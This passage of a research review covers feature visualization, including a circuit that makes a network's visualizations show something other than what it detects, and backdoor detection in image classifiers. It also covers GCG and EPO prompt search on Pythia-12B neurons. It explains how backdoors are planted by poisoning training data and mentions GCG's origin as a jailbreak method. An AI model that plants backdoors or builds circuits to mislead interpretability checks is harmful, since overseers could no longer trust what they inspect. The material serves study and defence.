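Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no references scored close to that. The visualizations therefore helped, but the photographs helped more. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Photographs still helped more on channels that the creators of the visualization method had picked as especially interpretable.

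Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how networks handle natural inputs. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but it doesn't show which references would better predict responses to adversarial noise. The task was also easy by design, since one test photograph activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. With either kind of reference, the test could miss a unit's moderate response to something else.

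Fel and colleagues ran a related study with 174 people. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which would activate a class output more. MACO's images improved their choices across three networks, while the older Fourier images didn't help significantly more than seeing no visualizations. The study didn't test photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO has closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. Other researchers test visualizations by planting a trigger in a network and checking whether people can recognize it in the pictures.

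### A network built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. They wanted a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when someone visualizes it. They combined an existing feather unit F, an existing donut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization at any stage of the search. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

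B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose k is 100, F is 8 and D is 3. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A equals the feather activation. During a visualization, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0 and A equals the donut activation. The search starts from noise and E never classifies its images as photographs, so the search increases the donut unit's activation from start to finish. E classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly.

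The team built such a circuit for every class output of Inception V1 and gave each class another class's visualization. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With a slightly different circuit, they made visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

A second trick doesn't need a classifier. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues modified ResNet-50, another image network, by adding units that stay inactive until activations exceed anything seen on natural images. Once active, these units control the search. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

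Both tricks exploit the difference between the images the search generates and natural images. On a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the activations from visualizations and photographs were closer together. The team had to let the added units switch on for some photographs, which lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%. A search that stayed closer to real images might be harder to manipulate, but a search over ordinary photographs is not immune, because the silent units could also change which photographs activate a unit most if the builder lowered their threshold.

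### How ordinary networks process the pictures

Most developers have no reason to build such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for unmodified networks. If a visualization of "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They used the method from *Feature Visualization* to make ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen class outputs of Inception V1. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations from visualizations and those from photographs. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

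The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that a visualization of a cat resembled photographs of cats no more than photographs of airplanes. It rose only in the last third. An unusual image source alone doesn't explain this, because photographs from two other datasets, one with no ImageNet classes, remained much more similar within each class, except in the last few layers.

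Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for class outputs visualized with this method. A visualization can reasonably differ from photographs in the early layers, which respond to edges and colors, but the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. They didn't test hidden units this way because only class outputs have a known correct answer. Other networks and methods may also behave differently.

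The check also favors realistic pictures, even when they don't show what the unit responds to. If a "cow" unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though it wrongly suggests that the unit responds to cows. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly also pass, since they are natural images, but they don't solve the problem of the lawn mower on grass.

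### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper proves that no method based only on extreme activations can guarantee good predictions for an arbitrary network. Geirhos and colleagues assume the best case, in which the visualization finds the exact inputs with the lowest and highest activations and reports both activations. A person then uses any rule they like to predict the activation f(x) of every other input. The theorem states that for every unit there is another unit with the same visualization for which the largest prediction error is at least

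(f_max − f_min) / 2

Always guessing halfway between the minimum and the maximum does just as well.

A unit with a single input between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose its activation has a minimum of 0 when the input is 0 and a maximum of 1 when the input is 1. One possible unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. Another rises in a straight line to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the visualization, but at 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1, so any prediction must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Neural networks can compute both functions, and knowing that the activation never falls as the input rises doesn't help. Of the function families the paper examines, only constants and straight lines with a single input are fully predictable.

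This also applies to natural examples. Two units can respond most strongly to the same five or ten photographs and still behave very differently on similar ones. Restricting the search to real images therefore satisfies the processing check but does not provide the guarantee.

The theorem concerns the worst case and still allows particular people to guess correctly about particular units, so it doesn't contradict the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, in which people predicted activations well above chance. Training may tend to produce units whose extreme activations are informative about their other activations, but Geirhos and colleagues leave this as an open question. They recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. They also report preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. Across 84 units, people did better when the first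 steps of the search followed a straighter path (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and interpretability), although a measure of straightness over the whole path showed no relationship.

### Newer methods

*VITAL* (2025) aims to make pictures more natural by matching the distribution of a network's internal features to that of real images. It reports that MACO and the older Fourier methods tend to repeat the same patterns across the picture. In its tests, a classifier with no special training on the categories recognized the intended class in 12.87% of the images MACO produced for ResNet50, compared with 69.11% of real ImageNet images. *VITAL*'s pictures are cleaner, but it still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

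Zhou and colleagues give up maximization altogether. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image and s(x) is the activation of a feature, they draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Larger values of β favor stronger activation. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of natural images, p(x). In practice, a diffusion model approximates p(x), and each denoising step also moves the image in a direction that increases the feature's activation. As with text, sampling doesn't require assuming that the highest-scoring result is typical.

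The team used 100 features from DINOv3, a large vision network, to compare this method with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which guides a diffusion model through text prompts. They tuned the methods to similar activation levels. Four people then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made it. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer.

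These ratings measure clarity, and the raters didn't have to predict how the features would respond to new images. A diffusion model that produces clear photographs therefore has an advantage even when it misrepresents the feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that looks unnatural but affects the model's output. If a feature responds both to wings and to a fine pattern of noise, their sampler will tend to show the wings.

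## Planted triggers in image classifiers

Researchers can rarely check a feature visualization against a correct answer, because they don't know in advance what a unit detects. They can create a correct answer by training a backdoor, also called a trojan, into the network. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that occurs when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Trigger inversion is the attempt to reconstruct that pattern from the trained network.

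Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the BadNets attack, in which the attacker picks a target label and a pattern, such as a white square in one corner. The attacker stamps the pattern on some training images and changes their labels to the target. The trained network then gives the target label whenever the pattern appears. It behaves normally on other images, so an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the backdoor.

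### Searching for the smallest patch

Neural Cleanse, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, assumes that the trigger is small. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern of colors Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it):

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each label y, the search looks for

min over m and Δ of [ ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m| ], over a set of clean images x

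Here f is the classifier, ℓ is its loss for label y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the patch makes the classifier assign more than 99% of the clean images to class y.

A planted trigger lets a small patch force every image into the trigger's target label, which would otherwise take a large patch. The method therefore looks for a label whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the patches for five labels have sizes 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives 14.8. The first label's patch is 75 below the median, so its score is 75 / 14.8, or about 5.1. The method flags small patches that score above 2.

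Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. All six scored above 3, while clean versions scored below 2. In four of the six, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The search recovered a patch in the right place each time, though it was smaller than the original and, on color images, often not white. When the team replaced the white squares with squares of randomly colored pixels, the method still detected all four backdoors, because its prior concerns the trigger's size and not its pattern.

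*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse is in effect a search for the smallest adversarial patch. It should therefore find a small, fixed pattern that works on any image, and struggle with other triggers. On a traffic-sign network with 32 by 32 pixel images, detection failed once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. A trigger that works on only one class of image requires a separate search for every pair of classes. Triggers that change the style of the whole picture are harder still, because Neural Cleanse's mask would have to cover nearly all of it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods limiting the trigger's size fail to detect such backdoors. Neural Cleanse also can't detect semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a meaningful feature of the scene, according to *Blind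 Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*.

A patch that works may not be the planted trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a search on a CIFAR-10 network that, for the label "airplane", returned something resembling an airplane. In *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020), researchers planted a 2 by 2 pixel trigger in each of ten traffic-sign networks and ran a similar search from 50 starting points per network. Only some of the recovered patches resembled the planted trigger, but all were equally effective.

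The difference between the recovered trigger and the planted one can matter for repairs. In the other two networks that Wang and colleagues tested, the planted trigger was designed to excite chosen internal neurons. The recovered patches were in the wrong place and about 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals. In one of these networks, the team disabled 30% of the neurons in a late layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered patch. The recovered patch then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network to ignore the recovered patch instead cut the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

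### Twelve trojans and nine methods

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the images a search returns help people identify the trigger. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on poisoned ImageNet data, which lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Type | Triggers | Poisoning | How often the trigger works |
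|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Paste a small picture at a random place in 1 of every 3,000 images | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Redraw 1 of every 3,000 images in that style | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Relabel about 1 of every 1,500 images, chosen because they already contain the object | 31–43% |

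Half of the patch and style trojans work only on images of one class. For example, the strawberry trigger makes the network label a red wolf as a goose.

The team compared seven existing methods and two new ones. TABOR, which builds on Neural Cleanse, searches over pixels and a mask, with extra penalties on the size of the trigger. The adversarial patch method also searches over pixels, but it pastes the patch into different images at random places and penalizes roughness. Four methods are versions of feature visualization. They target either the output for the trojan's label or internal neurons that strongly affect that output. They represent the image either as a sum of waves or through a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position and so tends to produce smooth shapes.

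The other three methods favor natural images more strongly. RFLA-Perturb (RFLA stands for robust feature-level adversaries) builds patches by altering the internal codes of an image generator. RFLA-Gen, one of the new methods, fine-tunes the generator to produce many different patches. SNAFUE, the other new method, builds patches with a generator, then searches a pool of about 265,000 natural images for those that produce similar activations in the network. It pastes the 300 closest matches into other images and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target label.

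Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the team kept the ten that best met the search objective. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw these images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all nine methods. The table shows the average result for each trojan type over its four trojans.

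| Method | What it searches | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Pixels and a mask | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualization of internal neurons | Waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Visualization of the output | Waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualization of internal neurons | CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
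| Visualization of the output | CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| RFLA-Perturb | Generator codes | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | Generator parameters | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | Natural images | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

### Whether the priors helped

The ranking of methods changes with the type of trojan. The three methods that use a generator or natural images perform best by a wide margin on natural-feature trojans. On patch trojans, the best method is visualizing the output through a CPPN, which isn't trained on photographs.

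TABOR scored highest on style trojans, for which Casper and colleagues loosened its penalties and let it alter the whole image. But its lead may partly reflect how people guess, since speckled noise may look more like jellybeans than like the other options. TABOR scored 45% on jellybeans, and two other methods with little natural-image prior, adversarial patches and wave-based visualization of internal neurons, scored 33% and 26%. Casper and colleagues conclude that no method was successful on styles in general.

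The comparison between adversarial patches and RFLA-Perturb is the closest to a controlled one. Both methods optimize a patch under random transformations, but the adversarial patch method searches over pixels and RFLA-Perturb uses a generator. On planted patches they score almost the same, with 48% for adversarial patches and 51% for RFLA-Perturb. On natural features, adversarial patches score 25% and RFLA-Perturb scores 80%. Stronger trojans can't explain why generators did so well on natural features, because the natural-feature triggers worked least reliably.

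A natural-image prior therefore helped when the trigger was an ordinary object. The evidence that it hurts with other triggers is weaker. Nearly every method did so badly on styles that a prior could hardly have lowered the scores. The smiley and the green star provide better evidence because they look least like anything in a photograph. SNAFUE, which can return only natural images, scored 34% on the smiley and 4% on the green star, while CPPN visualization of the output scored 97% and 73%. The two generator methods scored in between.

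A prior can also affect results without making images look like photographs. The two visualizations of the output maximize the same quantity and differ only in how they represent the image, but the CPPN version scored three times as high as the wave version.

Twelve trojans in one network are enough to support the large difference between methods on natural features, but not the finer rankings. With 100 judges, the standard error for one method on one trojan is at most five percentage points, but this doesn't indicate how the method would do on another trojan. RFLA-Gen scored 1% on the fork and between 86% and 100% on the other three natural features. Excluding the fork would raise its average to 94% and move it from third place to first. RFLA-Perturb, which also uses a generator, scored 98% on the fork. But on the sandwich and the donut, all three natural-image methods beat all six others.

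The choice of triggers also favored natural-image priors. Casper and colleagues picked objects that most people would recognize, and *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the call for entries to a later contest on the same network, says that this should make strongly regularized methods useful. An attacker could choose a meaningless pattern instead. The judges also chose from options that included the correct answer, whereas someone inspecting an unfamiliar network would have to think of it. Casper and colleagues say that planted trojans may be much easier to find than accidental bugs, because poisoning creates a strong link between the trigger and the label. Casper had also helped devise the three highest-scoring methods.

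### Failures that nobody planted

The team also used SNAFUE to look for existing weaknesses in a ResNet-18, a smaller network. For example, pasting a cat onto an envelope could make the network label the envelope a carton. SNAFUE returned 50,000 natural patches for 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, and 6.9% of the patches produced the intended wrong label at least half the time.

Natural patches did much worse when the two classes were unrelated. The researchers tried to make the network label clothing as traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. Patches from the generator usually worked on more than half of the images, but only one of 1,000 natural patches did. The experiment doesn't show whether few real objects cause such errors or SNAFUE is bad at finding them. Either way, someone who looked only at the natural patches would have missed most of the weaknesses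 that the generator exposed.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a contest held at a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants tried to beat the 49% record on the 12 known trojans. They could also use any method to identify four secret natural-feature triggers, with one guess for each.

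The entry RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen, set a new record. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page lists FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. FEUD searches over pixels, describes the result in words and then redraws it with a diffusion model. Prototype Generation optimizes pixels with only weak priors, to avoid images that look sensible but misrepresent the network. TextCAVs searches over words instead of images, translating each word into a direction in the network's activations and measuring how strongly a label's score responds to that direction.

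The guesses for the secret triggers were as follows, with each trigger's target label in the heading.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| TextCAVs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| FEUD | Correct | Basket | Correct | Correct |
| Prototype Generation | Correct | Correct | Correct | Christmas tree |
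| SNAFUE | Correct | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Guesses were not better when the images were more natural. SNAFUE, the only entry to search natural images, found one trigger, while Prototype Generation found three. FEUD produced the most realistic pictures of the four featured entries but missed the carrot trigger. Since each team interpreted its own results and made only four guesses, the results in the table reflect differences between the teams as well as between their methods.

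The two entries that found all four triggers also had the advantage of comparing the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for instance, ranked words by how much more strongly the trojaned network responded to them. The comparison filters out ordinary associations with the target label, but a defender who has only the suspect network can't make it.

Several of the wrong guesses look like ordinary associations. A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. Similarly, the search for an "airplane" trigger wrongly returned an airplane. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD both penalize triggers that resemble the target class, which further assumes that the attacker chose a trigger unlike that class.

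Across the benchmark and the competition, multiple methods helped people recognize the patch and natural-feature trojans, but the style trojans remained hard to identify. Casper, Yun and colleagues suggest that current techniques may not be able to interpret style triggers, or that people may not be able to recognize them in the pictures. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a later SaTML competition in which entrants tried to identify hidden triggers in models that forecast time series.

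## A fluency penalty on text search: the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B

Wang and colleagues recovered planted triggers by adjusting the pixels of a patch a little at a time. Text can't be adjusted this way. Bäuerle and Wexler point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can fade gradually from green to red, but there are no small steps between the words "green" and "red".

### From pixels to tokens

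A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that a search can change gradually. But the search usually ends at numbers that belong to no token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small model of image captions. The optimized embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they substituted those nearest words, the activations were lower than those from the best phrases in a corpus.

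A second method worked better. It starts with a weighted mixture of all the words at each position and gradually forces the mixture towards a single word. In the caption model, this produced higher activations than the corpus did. Bäuerle and Wexler then tried it on BERT, a larger Google model, and often failed to match the activations of the corpus sentences they had started from. In one run, the word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but its weight fell very low early in the search and couldn't recover. That left a choice among three word fragments that barely activated the neuron.

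### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG measures the score only on real tokens and uses the gradient only to choose which ones to try. Zou and colleagues designed it in 2023 to make chat models comply with harmful requests, but it works with any score that has a gradient. For instance, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) uses it to find a prompt that matches a given image.

Write the prompt in one-hot form, as a matrix of ones and zeros with one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary, and let g be the gradient of the score with respect to this matrix. Replacing token a at position i with token b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the score is

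g(i, b) − g(i, a)

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to compute g.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest values of g.
3. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a random position and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy and keep the one with the highest actual score.

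The last, greedy step is necessary because the gradient describes tiny changes, but a swap replaces a whole token. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) uses 20-token prompts, sets k and B to 256, and runs 1,000 rounds. Each round therefore shortlists 5,120 swaps and tests at most 256 of them.

The shortlist is a rough guide to which swaps will raise activation. In Cardoso and colleagues' analysis of features in Gemma 2 2B, swaps near the bottom of the shortlist raised activation almost as often as swaps near the top, but the top swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

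### Eight prompts with eight penalties

EPO, the method of Thompson and colleagues, adds a cross-entropy penalty to GCG's objective and keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 10. To compensate for being one nat per token less predictable, a prompt must gain 10 units of activation at λ = 10 but only 0.1 units at λ = 0.1.

In each round, the search makes 32 altered copies of each prompt, each by swapping one token for another from a shortlist of 512 for that position. It then scores all 256 copies under each of the eight objectives and selects the best copy for each. The same copy can be selected for several values of λ, and the search did substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues prevented this. A copy can also be selected for a different λ from its parent's, so a useful change found under a weak penalty can carry over to a prompt with a strong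 one.

The prompts tend to stop improving, so every 30 rounds the search restarts from a single prompt. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt for that λ and discards the other seven. The results are worse at first, but within 10 rounds they are usually better than before at every level of fluency. With only one prompt and λ set to 0, EPO reduces to GCG.

The result is a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt beats on both activation and fluency. A person can then choose among them.

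### A frontier for the word "dog"

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open model with 36 layers and 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained the model on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile (*Pythia*, 2023). All the EPO prompts were 12 tokens long and started from random tokens. Thompson and colleagues also used Pythia-12B to compute the cross-entropy.

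The goal of one test was to find prompts after which the model would predict the token "dog". The score was the logit of "dog" (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) minus the highest logit of any other token. A score of 0 means a tie, and each additional unit multiplies the odds of "dog" over that token by about 2.7.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) | Logit difference |
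|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your | 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 |
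| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 |

Most of the gain in score comes from the first increases in perplexity. Raising perplexity from 94 to 208, or 0.8 nats in log-perplexity, adds 2.1 to the score. Raising it from 341 to 6,718, or 3 nats, adds only 1, and the last step adds just 0.05 for another nat. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would get a prompt that is barely stronger and much harder to read.

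The first five prompts all fall below 6 nats, the level Thompson and colleagues treat as plausible for real text. The fourth and fifth are still hardly good English, so the limit excludes the worst gibberish but doesn't guarantee fluency.

The frontier also depends on a rule, unrelated to fluency, that rejected any prompt containing the letters "dog". Without it, the search often just repeated the word. The rule led the search to related words such as "canine" and "animaux", French for "animals".

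### The "example" neuron

The most detailed test concerns neuron 5 in layer 10 (L10.N5). Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. When the activation was above 5, the prompt almost always contained a phrase that introduces an example. The following prompts are a selection from their results.

| Kind of cue | Prompt | Cross-entropy (nats) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
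| Ordinary | Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| Ordinary | Cookies are for your domain or path. ex. if | 3.49 | 6.29 |
| Misspelled | company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| Misspelled | Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Doubled | priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Doubled | arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
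| Doubled | Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| Ordinary, after gibberish | Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| Ordinary, after gibberish | following column: Thedate*KKril%). example, | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron also responds to "eg", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", even though a misspelled word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, so the neuron doesn't depend on one particular token. Earlier layers have probably combined the fragments into something close to the meaning "example" before layer 10.

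Thompson and colleagues report that combinations such as "i.e. for example" activate the neuron more strongly than either phrase alone. The table gives only weak support for this. The fluent prompt that ends in "so for example" has higher activation and better fluency than the one with "ie example, if", and the two highest activations come from prompts with ordinary cues. However, the prompts also differ in their other words, which clearly affect activation. The phrase "so for example" yields 7.34 after one set of words and 10.13 after another. A fair test of doubled cues would compare different cues after the same words.

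### Search compared with a scan of the Pile

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running the model on a large corpus and collecting the passages that activate it most. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile for L10.N5 and kept the top 64 passages. EPO's prompts reached higher activations than these passages. Even at a cross-entropy of 4 nats, close to the average for real text, they activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more.

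A broader comparison was less favorable to the search. It used the residual stream, a running total of the outputs of all the layers so far, which in Pythia-12B has 5,120 numbers for each token. The team drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for text whose residual stream aligned with each direction. They compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Some directions are easier to match than others, so they rescaled each alignment a as

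z = (a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts. With no limit on fluency, EPO achieved the highest alignments. When the team counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the results were similar to those of the scan, which came out slightly ahead.

The limit applied only to EPO, because passages from the Pile are natural by definition. Real corpora contain some very unpredictable text, such as code and tables, so the scan could use passages the limit would have excluded. For L10.N5, on the other hand, EPO had the benefit of 60 runs. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a search held to fluent text does about as well as a moderately large scan. EPO has a clear advantage when the text can be less natural.

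The compute needed for search depends on how many neurons someone wants to study. One run tests 256 copies of 12 tokens in each of 300 rounds, or about 0.9 million tokens, and takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor. A search of sixty runs for one neuron processes about 55 million tokens. Leaving out the gradient calculations, a scan of 500 million tokens takes about as much compute as nine such searches, but it can cover thousands of neurons at once.

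Scanning a corpus can miss some of what a neuron responds to, too. For a "race" neuron in the caption model, Poerner and colleagues found that the best corpus phrase mentioned only horses, while their search returned words for both horse and motorcycle racing. The choice of corpus can also change what a neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated one BERT neuron in three corpora. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and cases. Across four corpora, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

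EPO doesn't fully avoid this problem. Pythia-12B learned to predict text from the Pile, so a fluency penalty based on its predictions favors text typical of the Pile. That may be why some prompts for L10.N5 contain "immunohistochemical staining" and "appellees", terms from medical papers and court rulings.

The model may have seen phrases that the scan didn't find. The scan's 500 million tokens are about 0.15% of the Pile, and a common typing error such as "exmaple" very likely occurs somewhere in the rest. Thompson and colleagues say the model has "probably never seen" the phrase "example f.ie." in training. That claim is easy to check, because *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index of the whole Pile that can count exact phrases.

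### Where the search fails

Across the 60 runs on L10.N5, the best activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts below 5 nats. Many unrelated kinds of text can produce activations of up to 5, so a researcher whose only run ended at 2.4 could easily have missed the connection with examples. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO just once on each of six other neurons, so those results are much less reliable.

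The random starting prompts explain only part of the variation. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, and the gap between the best and worst final activations was typically about 20% of the highest activation in their corpus. The random choice of swaps alone can lead the search to different local peaks.

Swapping one token at a time also makes two-token words hard to find. Suppose that replacing both tokens would raise the activation by 2 without affecting fluency, but replacing only the first would raise the cross-entropy by 0.5 and add nothing to the activation. At λ = 1 this intermediate step lowers the objective by 0.5, so the search will usually discard it in favor of other copies and never make the second swap. The step is more likely to survive in a prompt with a small λ, which reduces the fluency penalty. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*,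 a later adaptation of EPO to sparse autoencoder features, sometimes replaces several tokens at once. Graham and colleagues periodically let a language model rewrite whole prompts.

The fluency penalty can itself produce strange text. In the sparse autoencoder experiments, the model gave unusually high probabilities to fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the start of a text, so the penalty tended to produce prompts that began with them. The researchers fixed this by putting the standard opening of a chat before each prompt. Later benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether a fluency penalty makes the results more useful.

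Even a successful search may not explain a neuron that has several meanings. Neuron 1000 in layer 3 responded to words such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list markers such as "1:" and to the word "depending", even at its highest activations. EPO activated it more than any passage in the scan, but Thompson and colleagues couldn't work out what it does. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) found many such neurons in the early layers of Pythia models, each of which may respond to a large set of unrelated phrases. L10.N5 also has several meanings at activations below 5. A search for its maximum finds the example-related phrases but reveals little about the weaker responses, which may be much more common in ordinary text.

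### Revealing or exploiting the neuron

Thompson and colleagues think that L10.N5 responds to several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. They call prompts such as "example f.ie." adversarial attacks, but also consider them evidence about the circuit behind the neuron. If separate parts of the model detect "example" and "i.e." and the neuron adds their signals, a prompt that combines both cues would reveal the addition. Ordinary text would rarely reveal it, because people seldom use both phrases together.

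The extra activation could also be a side effect of how networks store information. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. If feature i has strength a(i) and direction v(i), the network's reading of feature j is

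a(j) + Σ a(i) · (v(j) · v(i)), summed over all other features i

The sum is interference from the other features. If each overlap is 0.2, one feature with a strength of 3 adds 0.6 to the reading, and five such features add 3. Natural inputs activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but a search can find combinations of features that natural inputs never contain. Stevinson and colleagues tested this account on small artificial networks and image classifiers, not on neurons in language models.

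For "i.e. for example", the first explanation is more plausible, because each phrase activates the neuron by itself and both introduce an example. Interference is a more likely explanation for the gibberish prompts with activations above 10. Their cues are ordinary, so the additional activation must come from the preceding words, which have no obvious connection with examples. Those words could also follow a real pattern that nobody has recognized. For instance, three of the fourteen prompts that Thompson and colleagues list for the neuron contain "percent" or "percentage".

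Graham and colleagues argue that a shortcut found by a search can be informative. If a feature responds to particular words instead of the concept they express, a prompt that exploits those words reveals something true about the feature. They still inspect the results by hand to separate such cases from meaningless artifacts.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) takes a more systematic approach. It starts from real passages that activate a neuron, replaces their important tokens with likely alternatives and keeps the versions that still activate it strongly. Similar small edits could show whether adding "i.e." to a sentence with "for example" reliably raises L10.N5's activation. If it does, that would be good evidence of how the neuron combines its inputs, but little evidence of how often, or why, it is active in ordinary text.

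## Two benchmarks that rank the methods differently

Two benchmarks gave opposite results on whether EPO, which penalizes disfluent text, or GCG, which doesn't, more strongly activates sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of Gemma 2 2B. In ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, EPO beat GCG 92.4% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues published the other comparison in February 2026, alongside a new search method called ADAPT. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the 486 features they tested.

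### What each benchmark counts

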